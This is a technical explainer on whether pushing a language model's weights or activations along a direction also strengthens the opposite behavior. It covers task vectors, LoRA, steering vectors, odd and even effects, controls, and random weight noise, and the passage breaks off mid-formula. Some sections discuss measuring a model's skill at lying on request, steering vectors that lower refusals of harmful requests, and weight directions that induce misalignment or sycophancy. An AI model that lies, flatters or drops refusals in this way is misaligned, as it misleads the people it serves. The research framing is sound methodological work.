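# Whether directions that improve a behavior also improve its opposite

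## What the claim means and how it can be tested

A language model is made of numbers, and most ways of changing its behavior after training move some of them in a chosen direction. Engineers can train the model further, which changes its stored parameters, or add a vector to its internal state while it runs. Either change can also be made in the opposite direction. If one direction makes a model more honest, the obvious guess is that the opposite direction makes it less honest and that the original direction does not help it lie. Some experiments support this guess, but others seem to find that a single direction strengthens both a behavior and its opposite.

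The claim that a direction which improves a behavior also improves its opposite has at least four meanings, and an experiment that settles one can leave the others open. Whether the claim is true affects how well researchers can separate what a model can do from what it tends to do, and whether a safety filter can accept or reject a change to a model based on its direction.

### Weights, activations and the ways to move them

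A model's weights are numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while the model answers. Its activations are the numbers it computes from a particular input, so they vary between prompts and between words. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, every layer reads a running vector of activations (the residual stream) and adds its own output to it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the stream at any layer as the input's starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. A researcher can extend this sum by adding another vector by hand.

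Fine-tuning trains a model further on a narrower set of examples, which changes its weights. A task vector is the fine-tuned weights minus the original weights, so it contains every change the training made. Researchers can add this vector to a model at half or double strength, or subtract it. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) compute the same kind of difference for safety training by subtracting the base model's weights from the aligned model's.

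LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that trains fewer parameters. It freezes the original weight matrix W and learns an update ΔW = BA, called an adapter, where B and A are thin matrices. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, a full update has about 16.8 million parameters, and a rank-8 LoRA update has 65,536.

A steering vector changes a model's activations while it runs and leaves its weights unchanged. To compute the vector v, researchers usually average the activations on examples that show a behavior and subtract the average on examples that do not. They then replace an activation h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) states the working assumption that adding the direction induces the behavior and subtracting it suppresses the behavior.

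In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first fit a reward model to human preferences, then train a language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, *From Weights to Activations*, 2026). These scores have a sign too, so one can ask what happens when someone flips it.

### How a weight update shifts activations

Within a single layer, these methods are nearly equivalent. A layer's linear step takes an input h and returns Wh + b, where b is a constant vector called the bias. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu et al., 2026) expresses each method as a change to W or b with a multiplier m, then determines how far the output moves.

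| Method | What changes | Shift in the layer's output |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | W and b | m(ΔW h + Δb) |
| LoRA adapter | W, by BA | m(BA h) |
| Steering vector | b only | m v |

The steering vector's shift is the same for every input, but the other two shifts depend on h. The smallest possible LoRA adapter has rank 1, and its update is a column b times a row a. For an input z, it adds the fixed direction b with weight a·z. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) describes this as a steering vector with an input-dependent weight. That weight can be positive or negative, so the same adapter at the same setting can push along b on one prompt and against b on another. An adapter that seems to strengthen two opposite behaviors may therefore be pushing in opposite directions on different inputs.

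The vector an adapter adds sometimes depends only slightly on the input. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) put LoRA adapters on one layer of Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, and trained it on tasks such as always choosing the risky option. They recorded the vector the adapter added at 40 word positions, half of them in an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. They compared these vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and -1 when they point opposite ways. Almost every pair had an absolute value close to 1. So the adapter was adding a vector along a single line, though the absolute value doesn't show which way along the line it pushed. On a task about numerical functions, the team also used the average of the added vectors as an ordinary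 steering vector. It matched the adapter in early layers, but with more variance and worse generalization.

In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compare changes to weights with changes to activations in the gated blocks that most current models contain. To first order, a small shift in the activations entering a block has the same form as a small change to the block's weights, except that only a shift after the block can reproduce a change to its last matrix. They warn that this equivalence may break when the changes are large.

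### Four readings of the claim

Suppose a push makes a model more honest, and lying is the opposite behavior. The claim could then mean any of these:

1. One push, in one direction, raises the rates of both behaviors. The model tells more truths unprompted and also more lies.
2. The push and its reversal both raise the same behavior. The model becomes more honest whichever way one moves it.
3. The push raises the skill at both behaviors. Asked to be accurate, the model is more accurate; asked to deceive, it deceives better.
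4. After the push, the opposite is cheaper to reach. Less further training, or a shorter prompt, turns the model into a liar than would have been needed before.

None of these implies another. For example, a model can become better at lying on request while lying less often when nobody asks, so the claim would hold for its skill at lying but not for how often it lies. Much of the work in interpreting an experiment is deciding which of the four it tested.

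### When both rates can rise

If every response is either honest or a lie, the rates of honesty and lying add up to 1, so one can rise only if the other falls. Both can rise only if other kinds of response, such as hedging, refusing or changing the subject, become less common.

Suppose a model answers honestly with probability 0.30, lies with probability 0.10, and hedges or refuses with probability 0.60. After a push, these probabilities are 0.45, 0.20 and 0.35. Honesty rose by 0.15 and lying by 0.10, while hedging or refusing fell by 0.25. Reporting that the push raised both behaviors would be accurate but rather misleading, because its main effect was to make the model commit to an answer more often.

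The push also raised the share of lies among responses that commit to an answer, from 25% to about 31%. A push that only removed hedging would have multiplied the truth and lie rates by the same factor (to 0.45 and 0.15, for example) and left that share at 25%. The three rates therefore measure both how often the model commits to an answer and how often it lies when it does.

Xu and colleagues build this split into their measurements. They compare two matched answers to the same question, one that shows a trait and one that shows its opposite. They treat the probability of each answer as the probability that the model gives any task-valid answer, which they call utility, times the probability that it prefers that side. Utility is the same for both answers, so it cancels in the ratio of their probabilities. In the example, utility rises from 0.40 to 0.65 while the log odds of honesty fall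 from 1.10 to 0.81, so both behaviors become more frequent while the preference between them shifts toward lying.

Their interpretation of the common factor as utility needs some care. In their restaurant example, low utility means garbled text or a stray Python script. But the arithmetic counts every response outside the matched pair as lost utility, even a careful hedge, which may be the best answer available. A test of opposite rates should therefore record what the responses outside the pair were, not only that they became less frequent.

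### Forward, backward, and the odd and even parts

The second reading concerns one behavior and two pushes, and a little calculus makes it exact. Fix a direction v of length 1 and let f(a) be the measured rate or score after a push of size a, with f(0) for the untouched model. For small pushes,

f(a) = f(0) + a(g·v) + (a²/2)(vᵀHv) + …

Here g is the gradient, the slope of the score in each coordinate, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which gives the curvature. Replacing a with -a changes the sign of the slope term and leaves the curvature term unchanged.

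Nobody needs to know g or H to separate the two kinds of effect. Three measurements are enough, and the split is valid for large pushes too:

- odd part = (f(a) - f(-a))/2
- even part = (f(a) + f(-a))/2 - f(0)

The odd part of the effect changes sign when the push is reversed, while the even part stays the same. Suppose a model scores 50 untouched, 70 after the forward push and 36 after the backward push. The odd part is (70 - 36)/2 = 17 and the even part is (70 + 36)/2 - 50 = 3. The forward push therefore gains 17 + 3 = 20 points, and the backward push loses 17 - 3 = 14. Most of the effect depends on which way the model is pushed, and the even part adds 3 points either way.

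For both pushes to raise the score, the even part must be positive and larger than the odd part in absolute size. For example, if the score is 50 without a push and 60 and 56 with the two pushes, the odd part is 2 and the even part is 8. If the behavior and its opposite are the only possibilities, an even part of +3 for one means -3 for the other, so pushes that both raise one score must both lower the other. This is one reason to keep the first two readings separate.

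Measuring a behavior in percentages also creates spurious even parts. Suppose a behavior has a base rate of 5%, and a push changes its log-odds by exactly +2 forward and -2 backward, so the effect is purely odd in log-odds. The rate rises to about 28% one way and falls to 0.7% the other. In percentage points, the odd part is 13.7 and the even part is 9.4, and the even part comes entirely from the floor at zero. When rates are near 0% or 100%, researchers should also compute the split in log-odds, and should distrust an even part that disappears on that scale.

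Real curves mix odd and even parts. Xu and colleagues varied the multiplier from negative to positive for fine-tuned weights, LoRA adapters and steering vectors. Preference log-odds changed roughly linearly near zero and flattened out further away. Utility peaked near zero and declined as the multiplier moved away in either direction. These shapes suggest that preference is mostly odd for small multipliers and that the damage to utility is largely even, though Xu and colleagues do not divide their curves into odd and even parts.

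The even part can also be so large that reversing a harmful vector still leaves the model worse than it was without steering. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, built steering vectors meant to make models refuse harmful requests and found that some reduced refusals. Qwen2.5-7B refused 78% of such requests without steering and between 36% and 44% with the vector, depending on the layer. Reversing the vector at one of those layers gave 68%, which is better than the original vector but still below the unsteered model. If both signs were applied at equal strength, the even part is between -22 and -26 percentage points, larger in magnitude than the odd part. When the team instead removed a small component of the vector lying along directions of high curvature, refusals at that layer rose to 98%. They attribute this to such directions disrupting the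 model whichever sign is used.

Their curvature is not quite the H of the expansion above, because they compute it around the steering vector instead of zero, so it describes the neighborhood of an already steered model. Results from activations also may not carry over to weights, because the equivalence that Adila and colleagues derive drops second-order terms, and the leading even effects are second-order. An even part found by steering may be missing from the matching weight update or differ in size.

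### Skill and cost

A model can improve at both telling the truth on request and lying on request without necessarily getting worse at anything else.

A behavior and its opposite should often improve together. For example, suppose a model takes a quiz with four options per question, can identify the right answer on a fraction k of the questions, and guesses on the rest. When asked for right answers, it succeeds with probability k + (1 - k)/4. When asked for wrong answers, it avoids the right answer where it can identify it and guesses elsewhere, so it succeeds with probability k + 3(1 - k)/4. Raising k from 0.4 to 0.8 raises the first probability from 55% to 85% and the second from 85% to 95%, so training that only added knowledge would also improve deliberate error. Such a finding would support the third reading, but it would leave open whether the model ever errs on purpose without being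 asked.

To test skill, researchers therefore need to ask for each behavior explicitly, before and after the push, and score how well the model carries it out. A test of rates should instead count how often the model shows each behavior without being asked. A study that mixes the two, for instance by prompting for deception and reporting how often it occurs, measures something closer to obedience.

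The fourth reading is that the push makes the opposite behavior easier to bring out later, which a single measurement after the push cannot test. The test has to give the original and pushed models the same further training or the same kind of prompt, then count how many examples, steps or attempts each needs to reach a fixed level of the opposite behavior. The pushed model may well show less of the opposite at the start and still reach that level sooner. LessWrong's entry *Waluigi Effect* covers a related question, how easily a prompt can switch a chatbot to a diametrically opposite personality. A fair comparison would also track some unrelated behavior, since the push might make the model easier to change in every respect, not just toward the opposite.

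### Signed directions, subspaces and true opposites

The vectors v and -v are opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of -1, but a subspace that contains one also contains the other, because a subspace is the set of all linear combinations of some directions. Projecting an update onto the line through a unit vector u means multiplying it by the matrix uuᵀ, which stays the same when u is replaced with -u. The same holds for the projections onto larger subspaces that Ponkshe and colleagues use. Their overlap measure is the share of an update's squared length that remains after projection, so an update and its exact reversal get the same score.

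Two updates that lie in the same subspace use the same axes, but they may point the same way along those axes, opposite ways, or the same way on some and opposite ways on others. Ponkshe and colleagues observed that the leading directions of safety training strengthen useful and harmful updates alike. This result describes a subspace, so it does not show that a push with a fixed sign along any one direction strengthens both.

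The statement also concerns math problems and harmful instructions, which are not opposites. Opposites lie at two ends of the same scale, as do honesty and lying, accuracy and deliberate error, or refusing and complying. Giving dangerous instructions is not the opposite of honesty or accuracy, because a model can do it honestly and accurately. If a push toward honesty also made a model give dangerous instructions more often, that would be a side effect, probably an important one, but it would not be evidence about opposites.

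Even on one scale, the reverse of a vector need not be the vector for the opposite trait. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) has separate vectors for the two poles of each of five personality dimensions, and gives the cosine similarity between those for "outgoing" and "solitary" as -0.843. The two are strongly opposed, but exact opposites would score -1, and about 29% of the squared length of either vector is perpendicular to the other. Subtracting the "outgoing" vector therefore moves a model's activations most of the way toward "solitary" but misses whatever is particular to solitude.

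*The Assistant Axis* (2026) constructs vectors for traits such as "dramatic" and "acerbic" from pairs of instructions, one encouraging the trait and one discouraging it. Each vector is the average activation of the encouraged responses minus that of the discouraged ones. A model instructed not to be acerbic may be warm, or merely neutral, so the reverse of the vector points toward the trait's absence. Experiments are needed to determine whether a larger push in that direction produces the opposite trait.

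### Controls

Testing any of the four readings requires pushing both ways along a direction by equal amounts, comparing the results with those from random directions, and measuring coherence. Published experiments tend to do only some of these.

A test needs both signs because a forward push alone cannot separate the odd part from the even part. It also needs the unsteered model because f(0) appears in the even part. Some common measures leave out the unsteered model. Azizi and colleagues report an "anti-steer rate", the share of inputs on which a steered model gives the wanted first word less probability than an unwanted one. Random vectors scored 60% to 86% on it in most conditions. But the measure compares the two words only under steering, so a good part of that figure could come from a tendency the model already had.

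Equal size usually means equal vector length. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) describes a sensible way to match it, using five random vectors scaled to the steering vector's length and held fixed across all questions and answer formats. Matching length is a minimum requirement, since vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts. In one Llama model that Azizi and colleagues studied, a component with 2.6% of the steering vector's squared length accounted for essentially all the change in the model's word predictions. A useful second check would be to compare vectors scaled to change the output distribution by the same amount.

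Steering along random directions shows what a push of a given size does when it targets no particular behavior, and the results vary. *Angular Steering* (2025), which rotates activations within a plane, reports that a plane spanned by two random directions had little or no effect in five of six models. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered a model named OLMo toward and away from story events labeled SOCIAL, with 100 matched random seeds at each of six strengths. At strength 16, the random direction did have an effect, lowering the measure by 6.58 percentage points compared with no steering. Compared with the random direction, steering toward SOCIAL events raised the measure by 23.70 points and steering away lowered it by 17.78.

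Those four conditions allow a complete decomposition into odd and even parts. The odd part is 20.7 points with either baseline, but the even part is +3.0 measured against the random direction and -3.6 measured against no steering. A small even part can change sign with the choice of baseline, and the random baseline here was a single vector. Running several random vectors, each forward and backward, would give a much better estimate of the effect of a vector's size alone. Without those runs, an even part of three or four points is weak evidence for any conclusion.

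Coherence matters because incoherent output still gets a score. A classifier that looks for refusals, for example, will count nonsense as compliance. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested steering strengths from 1 to 20 and found that trait expression rose at first, peaked at low to moderate strength and then fell, while coherence dropped steadily toward zero. An experimenter who tried only strong steering in each direction could therefore see the trait reduced both times and wrongly conclude that opposite directions have the same effect on it, when the model had simply become incoherent.

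One remedy is to compare pushes at the same coherence instead of the same strength. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) describes searching for the strength at which coherence reaches a fixed score of 80 and measuring the trait there. In a test of opposites, matching coherence can require pushes of different sizes, because the two signs may degrade the model at different rates. Xu and colleagues allow for this by fitting separate decay curves to positive and negative pushes. The odd and even parts are defined at equal size, so the equal-size comparison has to come first. If the sign-blind effect vanishes once coherence is matched as well, it probably came from damage to the model.

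## Adding and subtracting task vectors and random weight changes

A task vector can be added to a model's weights or subtracted from them, which makes it easy to test a change and its exact opposite. In most of these experiments, reversing the change reverses its effect. Several also have a large even part, an effect that is the same in both directions, and it usually makes the model worse. Random weight changes to large models are the main exception.

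### Task arithmetic

Write the task vector as τ = θ₁ - θ₀, where θ₀ stands for the pretrained weights and θ₁ for the fine-tuned ones. In task arithmetic, any model with the same architecture can receive a multiple of that vector:

θ_new = θ + λτ

If θ is the original model, λ = 1 gives the fine-tuned model and λ = 0.5 gives the weights halfway between the two. Negation uses a negative λ, which moves the weights from θ in the opposite direction, to values that training never produced.

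*A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-Tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-Random Initialization* (Sun and Raskutti, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect negation to undo the task. It proves that the output of a very wide fine-tuned transformer equals the pretrained output, plus a term proportional to the weight change, plus an error that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the width. If the same approximation holds for the negated weight change, subtracting the vector shifts every output by the same amount as adding it, in the opposite direction. The changes in accuracy need not be equal and opposite, because a model that already picks the right answer gains no accuracy from giving it a higher score.

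Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) ran the original tests in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, using CLIP, a family of image classifiers that match pictures to text labels. They made task vectors for eight tasks, such as recognizing traffic signs or satellite images. For comparison, they added random vectors that were the same size as the task vector in every layer. The table shows average accuracy on the eight tasks, in percent, and the odd and even parts calculated from it.

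| CLIP model | Untouched | Vector added | Vector subtracted | Random vector | Odd part | Even part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 (smallest) | 48.3 | 90.2 | 24.0 | 45.7 | 33.1 | +8.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 55.2 | 92.5 | 21.3 | 53.1 | 35.6 | +1.7 |
| ViT-L/14 (largest) | 64.8 | 94.0 | 19.0 | 60.9 | 37.5 | -8.3 |

The odd part of the effect, which reverses sign when the task vector is subtracted instead of added, is larger than the even part in all three models. The split is only approximate, because Ilharco and colleagues chose the scaling coefficient λ for the subtraction on held-out data, so the added and subtracted vectors may differ in size.

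Across these models, those that gain more from fine-tuning lose less from subtraction. The smallest gains 41.9 points and loses 24.3, while the largest gains 29.2 and loses 45.8. If the effect were purely odd, each model's loss would equal its gain. The difference is probably because the largest model starts with a higher score, so it has less to gain and more to lose. These figures are averages over eight tasks, so within one model the tasks with the largest gains may still have the largest losses.

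Subtracting the task vectors did little harm outside the target task. Accuracy on ImageNet, a general image-recognition test, fell by 2.5 to 2.9 points. The random vectors lowered it by 1.9 to 2.6 points, so most of this drop seems to come from the size of the change rather than its direction.

Negating the task vectors made the classifiers less able to do the tasks, but it didn't teach them to avoid the right labels. The eight tasks have between 10 and 397 classes, and random guessing would average about 5% accuracy. A classifier that could identify the right label and avoided it would score below that, whereas the negated models scored 19% to 24%.

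In a second experiment, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early language model, on toxic internet comments and then subtracted the resulting vector from the original model. The share of toxic generations was 4.8% at the start, 57% after fine-tuning and 0.8% after subtraction. A random vector of the same size left it at 4.8%. In percentage points, the odd part is 28.1 and the even, sign-blind part is 24.1. The even part is that large mostly because a rate cannot fall below zero. In log-odds, which have no such floor, the odd part is 2.55 and the even part is 0.72.

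Subtracting the toxic vector also worked better than fine-tuning on comments with low toxicity scores, which brought the rate down only to 1.8% and did slightly more damage to the model's ability to predict ordinary text.

Negation even works when the vector comes from a different model. In *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, Park and Cho (2026) measured how fine-tuning one model changed the match between images and text prompts. They then reversed the sign of those changes and fitted an edit to another model's last layer to reproduce the reversed changes. Over 240 combinations, this lowered accuracy by 35.2 points on the task and 4.5 points on a control. The two models need not share an architecture, so the sign must reflect how fine-tuning changed the model's behavior, not just a direction in one model's weights.

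### Subtracting a personality

Reducing toxicity is different from producing kindness. Testing whether subtracting a task vector can induce the opposite trait requires a scale that runs from one trait to the other, with measurements that cover both ends.

Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, ran such a test with the Big Five personality traits. They fine-tuned Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ten times, once for the high end and once for the low end of each trait, using 10,000 example dialogues each time. Subtracting the original weights from each fine-tuned model's weights gave ten vectors. They then added or subtracted each vector at full strength, interviewed each resulting model with a 44-item personality questionnaire, and had a GPT model score the answers from 1 to 5. The GPT model's scores correlated at 0.92 with those of human raters.

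| Trait | Untouched | High vector added | High vector subtracted | Low vector added | Low vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.24 | 5.00 | 2.28 | 2.06 | 3.44 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.65 | 4.89 | 2.76 | 2.02 | 3.22 |
| Extraversion | 2.80 | 4.48 | 1.35 | 1.95 | 2.75 |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 4.69 | 2.60 | 1.33 | 3.60 |
| Neuroticism | 2.57 | 4.38 | 1.30 | 2.20 | 1.75 |

Adding the high vectors raises all five scores, and subtracting them lowers all five. The odd parts range from 1.05 to 1.57 points, and the even parts are smaller, from -0.60 to +0.27. The even part is negative only for openness and agreeableness, where the unmodified model's score is already 4.24 and has little room to rise.

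The low-trait vectors fail the test. Subtracting them leaves every trait's score below that of the untouched model, as the last column shows, so subtracting "low extraversion" does not induce extraversion. This contradicts Sun and colleagues' statement that subtracting a low-trait vector increased the score. For four of the five traits, subtracting the low vector does give a higher score than adding it, but for neuroticism it gives a lower one (1.75 versus 2.20).

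For all five low vectors, the even part is larger in magnitude than the odd part, so adding and subtracting the vector both move the trait in the same direction. Agreeableness has an odd part of -1.14 and an even part of -1.78, so the model scores as less agreeable whether one adds the disagreeable vector or subtracts it. Extraversion comes closest to balance, with an odd part of -0.40 and an even part of -0.45.

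The cause is probably damage to the models rather than a reversed personality. After subtraction, the models often answered with disclaimers such as "As an AI, I do not have feelings", which a judge rating warmth or curiosity will score low. Sun and colleagues suggest that all ten vectors also contain the habit of chatting like a person with feelings, and that subtracting any of them removes some of this habit. Consistent with this, the ten vectors have cosine similarities above 0.3 with each other, so even the vectors for the two ends of a trait point partly the same way.

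A shared component can't fully explain why adding and subtracting the vector both lower the score. If the score responded linearly to the weights, the two changes would move it in opposite directions, whatever the vector contained. The response must therefore be nonlinear, for example because the model stops playing a person at all. Testing a random vector of the same size would have shown how much of the drop any change of that size causes.

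### What contrastive weight steering removes

If the trouble is a component that both fine-tunes share, one remedy is to subtract one fine-tune from the other. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* proposes this under the name contrastive weight steering. A researcher fine-tunes one copy of the model on the behavior and another on its opposite, and takes the difference between the two weight changes:

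w = τ₊ - τ₋

Any two vectors τ₊ and τ₋ can be written as τ₊ = s + d and τ₋ = s - d, where s = (τ₊ + τ₋)/2 is their common part and d = (τ₊ - τ₋)/2 is their differing part. The contrast w = τ₊ - τ₋ equals 2d, so s cancels. If both sets of training examples are short, chatty and in English, the weight changes that produce short, chatty English largely cancel. For two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.3, the common part accounts for 65% of each vector's squared length, compared with 50% if they were at right angles. Subtracting a low-trait vector on its own reverses the whole common part along with the trait.

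Results from a related method suggest that the common part accounts for much of the damage. Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, compare several task vectors, find the directions they share, and remove these before negating the rest. This cut a language model's toxicity by 47% on one benchmark while preserving its performance on general knowledge. Negating the whole toxic vector lowered performance on knowledge and reasoning.

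*Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* reports that the contrastive direction can reduce sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or induce misalignment, and that it often generalizes further than activation steering before general capabilities degrade. It can also partly undo sycophancy introduced by a later fine-tune while keeping that fine-tune's gains. Measuring how similar a new update is to such a direction may also help with monitoring.

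The cancellation only removes what the two fine-tunes share. Any other difference between the two sets of examples stays in w, including length or tone if one side's examples are longer or blunter. The contrast may also be broader than intended. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) built a contrastive direction from a fine-tune on refusals and a fine-tune on compliance, then compared it with its own method, which edits only a selected circuit of the network. When both methods refused harmful requests equally often, contrastive steering almost always refused more harmless ones. This comparison comes from the paper that proposes the rival method, but the result is plausible, since a direction from "comply" to "refuse" may not distinguish requests that deserve refusal from those that don't.

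Contrastive steering is also a poor test of whether one direction improves both a behavior and its opposite. A weight change that helped with both, for instance by making the model commit to an answer more often, would tend to appear in both fine-tunes and therefore in s, which the method discards. A better test is to add the two task vectors instead of subtracting them, and then measure both behaviors.

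### A robot policy pushed both ways

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, examined task-vector negation in robot-control models, which take camera images and an instruction and output movements. They used a multitask model in simulation that already had ten skills. For each skill, they trained a separate expert from a common base model and subtracted the base weights from the expert's weights to get that skill's vector.

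For one skill, opening a drawer, they tried both adding the full task vector to the multitask model and subtracting it, and counted successes in 20 attempts. After subtraction, the model succeeded on 0% of drawer attempts and 100% of attempts at a control task. After addition, it succeeded on 50% of drawer attempts and 90% of control attempts. A random weight change of the same size reduced success on the drawer task by only about 25%.

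Wang and colleagues describe this as a sign asymmetry, and it is one, but the even part is larger. The unedited model opened the drawer in 20 of 20 attempts in a companion test, so f(0) is about 100%. That gives:

- odd part = (50 - 0)/2 = 25 points
- even part = (50 + 0)/2 - 100 = -75 points

If the baseline is instead the score after a random weight change (about 75%), the even part shrinks to -50 points, which is still twice the size of the odd part. The size of the weight change therefore explains perhaps a third of the damage common to adding and subtracting the vector, and the rest is specific to this vector's direction and its opposite. With 20 attempts, the true success rate behind a measured 50% could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%, but the even part stays larger than the odd part across that range. Scores also can't go below 0% or above 100%, so they miss any further change in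 the model. In log-odds, with half a success and half a failure added to each count to keep the values finite, the odd part is 1.9 and the even part is -5.6.

The starting model explains most of this. The multitask model already has the skill, so it probably sits near 1 on a scale along the drawer vector where the base model is at 0 and the expert is at 1. Subtracting the vector takes it back to about 0, where the skill is missing, and adding the vector takes it to about 2, past the point where the skill works best. Adding the same vector to the base model gives 95% success, so whether the vector appears to improve or harm the skill depends on which model is tested. The odd and even parts therefore depend on the starting model as well as the vector. A model that has already trained on a behavior is likely to be near its best performance, so moving in either direction makes it worse.

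The control result of 100% makes the method look more selective than it is, because the control was a single, unusually robust task that stayed at 100% even when Wang and colleagues subtracted its own vector. In their wider audit of ten skills, subtraction removed five while sparing a good part of the others, failed to remove three, and destroyed every skill in the remaining two cases. For the five removable skills, they then tuned the subtraction strength and tested from new starting positions. All five stayed at 0% success, but the other skills kept only 52% of their original success on average, ranging from 78% down to 4%. The vectors for different skills were almost at right angles, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.011, but this did not predict which skills would survive.

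Subtraction also left the drawer skill easy to recover. After 250 steps of retraining, the negated model was back to 85%, while a model that had never learned the task was still at 0%. A behavior can therefore stay easy to reach after its rate has fallen to zero. This is one skill and one training run, but it suggests that subtraction mostly disabled the skill without erasing it.

As with the image classifiers, the robot's failure to open a drawer is a lack of skill, not the opposite skill. The audit shows how two opposite weight changes affect one behavior, but not whether either change would help the robot with a contrary task, such as keeping the drawer shut.

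### Random weight changes as a baseline

In these experiments, random vectors had no measurable effect on GPT-2's toxicity, lowered CLIP's performance on the target tasks by two to four points, and reduced the robot's success by about a quarter. For large language models, however, random changes appear to improve performance on some tasks.

In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added small Gaussian noise to all the weights of Qwen2.5 models, an open family from Alibaba, and tested 500 noisy copies of each. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, none of the copies of the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) matched the original's score, while 64% of the copies of the largest (32 billion) matched or beat it. On Countdown, a number puzzle, the share rose from 8% for the smallest model to 60% for the largest. The copies tended to do better on some tasks and worse on others. Gan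 and Isola conclude that the weights of large pretrained models are surrounded by a "thicket" of experts. They use these experts by picking the best 50 of several thousand noisy copies and combining their answers by vote.

Part of the gain is superficial. In tests of a 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, the vote fixed the answer format on 19.0% of questions and corrected a wrong answer on 12.3%. If a model has a bad formatting habit, almost any weight change that weakens the habit may improve its score, which is one way that adding a change and subtracting it could both help.

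Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) replied in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* that the gains don't require changing the weights. After reproducing the improvements, they froze the model and added a random number to the score of each word or word fragment in its vocabulary, using the same numbers for every question. Picking the best 50 versions and combining their answers by vote raised one 7-billion-parameter model from 63.3% to 81.3% on a set of competition math problems, compared with 74.7% for noise in the weights. With equal budgets, the two methods did not differ significantly on 22 of 28 pairs of model and task, and each was significantly better on three.

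Dufour and colleagues attribute the gains to varied outputs, selection and voting, though they don't rule out useful structure near the pretrained weights. They also find that small weight changes act mainly by shifting the output scores. To first order, reversing the noise reverses those shifts. Adding and subtracting the same noise can still both raise accuracy, because opposite shifts may fix different sets of borderline questions.

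### How often both signs must help

The share of random directions that improve a task puts a lower limit on how many improve it in both signs. Draw a random change v from a distribution in which v and -v are equally likely, as they are with Gaussian noise. Suppose that adding v improves the task with probability p. By symmetry, subtracting v also improves it with probability p. Each sign therefore fails with probability 1 - p, and the probability that at least one of them fails is at most 2(1 - p). So the probability that both improve the task is at least

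1 - 2(1 - p) = 2p - 1

The lower limit is above zero only when p exceeds one half, as it does for the largest Qwen model on both tasks. With p = 0.64 on GSM8K, at least 28% of random directions would help whether added or subtracted. With p = 0.60 on Countdown, at least 20% would. The true shares could be much higher. On GSM8K, the share would be 41% if success in the two signs were independent, and it could be as high as 64%.

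The same reasoning applies to directions that do harm. None of the noisy copies of the smallest model matched its original GSM8K score, so practically every direction tested in that experiment should lower the score whether it is added or subtracted. Gan and Isola describe small models as sitting on local peaks of accuracy and large ones in valleys with higher ground nearby. The typical even part is negative for the small model and appears to be positive for the large one.

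An erratum to the study reports that the code gave weight matrices of the same shape the same noise. This does not affect the argument here, which depends only on the noise and its negative being equally likely, and they still were.

One of two more serious problems is that the reported shares include copies that only match the original score, as well as those that beat it. If a fraction t of the copies tie, the limit for real improvement drops to 2(p - t) - 1, which reaches zero when ties make up 14% of the copies on GSM8K or 10% on Countdown.

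The other problem is that all 500 copies are compared with the same measurement of the original model. Suppose the noise only reshuffled the answers to borderline questions. If the original's score happened to be 0.36 standard deviations below the average score after such reshuffling, 64% of the copies would still beat it. Chance of this kind probably doesn't explain the whole trend, since the share of copies that gain at least 5% also grows with model size. But it could easily explain the difference between 50% and 64%, and the limit depends entirely on that difference.

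The evidence that random directions help in both signs is therefore suggestive but weak. A direct test would take little compute. It would measure the original model many times, then rerun each of the 500 noise vectors with its sign reversed. Even a clear positive result would apply only to accuracy and would not show whether the same directions also make a model better at giving wrong answers on purpose.

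## Steering activations forward and backward

Researchers can reverse a steering vector by flipping its sign while the model runs, so they have plotted several traits with the same vector both added and subtracted. In most of these plots, the trait increases in one direction and decreases in the other, while unrelated abilities get worse in both. There are exceptions, and some vectors that detect a trait well shift it in the opposite direction from the one intended.

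### Building the vector and fixing its sign

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, use a typical method to build a steering vector. They take 256 pairs of completions, one showing a concept and the other its opposite, and record the model's activations at the last word position of the prompt. The vector is the difference between the average activations for the two sets, scaled to length 1.

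Suppose activations had only two coordinates, averaging (3, 1) on honest examples and (1, 1) on dishonest ones. The difference is (2, 0), or (1, 0) when scaled to unit length. Steering with a coefficient of +2 moves an activation of (2, 5) to (4, 5), and a coefficient of -2 moves it to (0, 5). The second coordinate, which might carry the topic of the conversation, does not change.

The subtraction determines this vector's sign, which other methods do not determine. *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024) uses principal component analysis, which finds the line along which the differences between paired examples are largest. This method maximizes a squared projection, which is the same for v and -v, so someone has to look at the labeled examples to decide which direction along the line is "aligned".

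### Linear gains and quadratic losses

Wolf and colleagues prove two bounds, one for the behavior being steered and one for everything else. For the behavior, they score each answer +1 if it is aligned and -1 if it is misaligned. The average score B is therefore the probability of an aligned answer minus the probability of a misaligned one. With steering coefficient r and starting score B₀,

B(r) ≥ tanh(Δλr + arctanh B₀)

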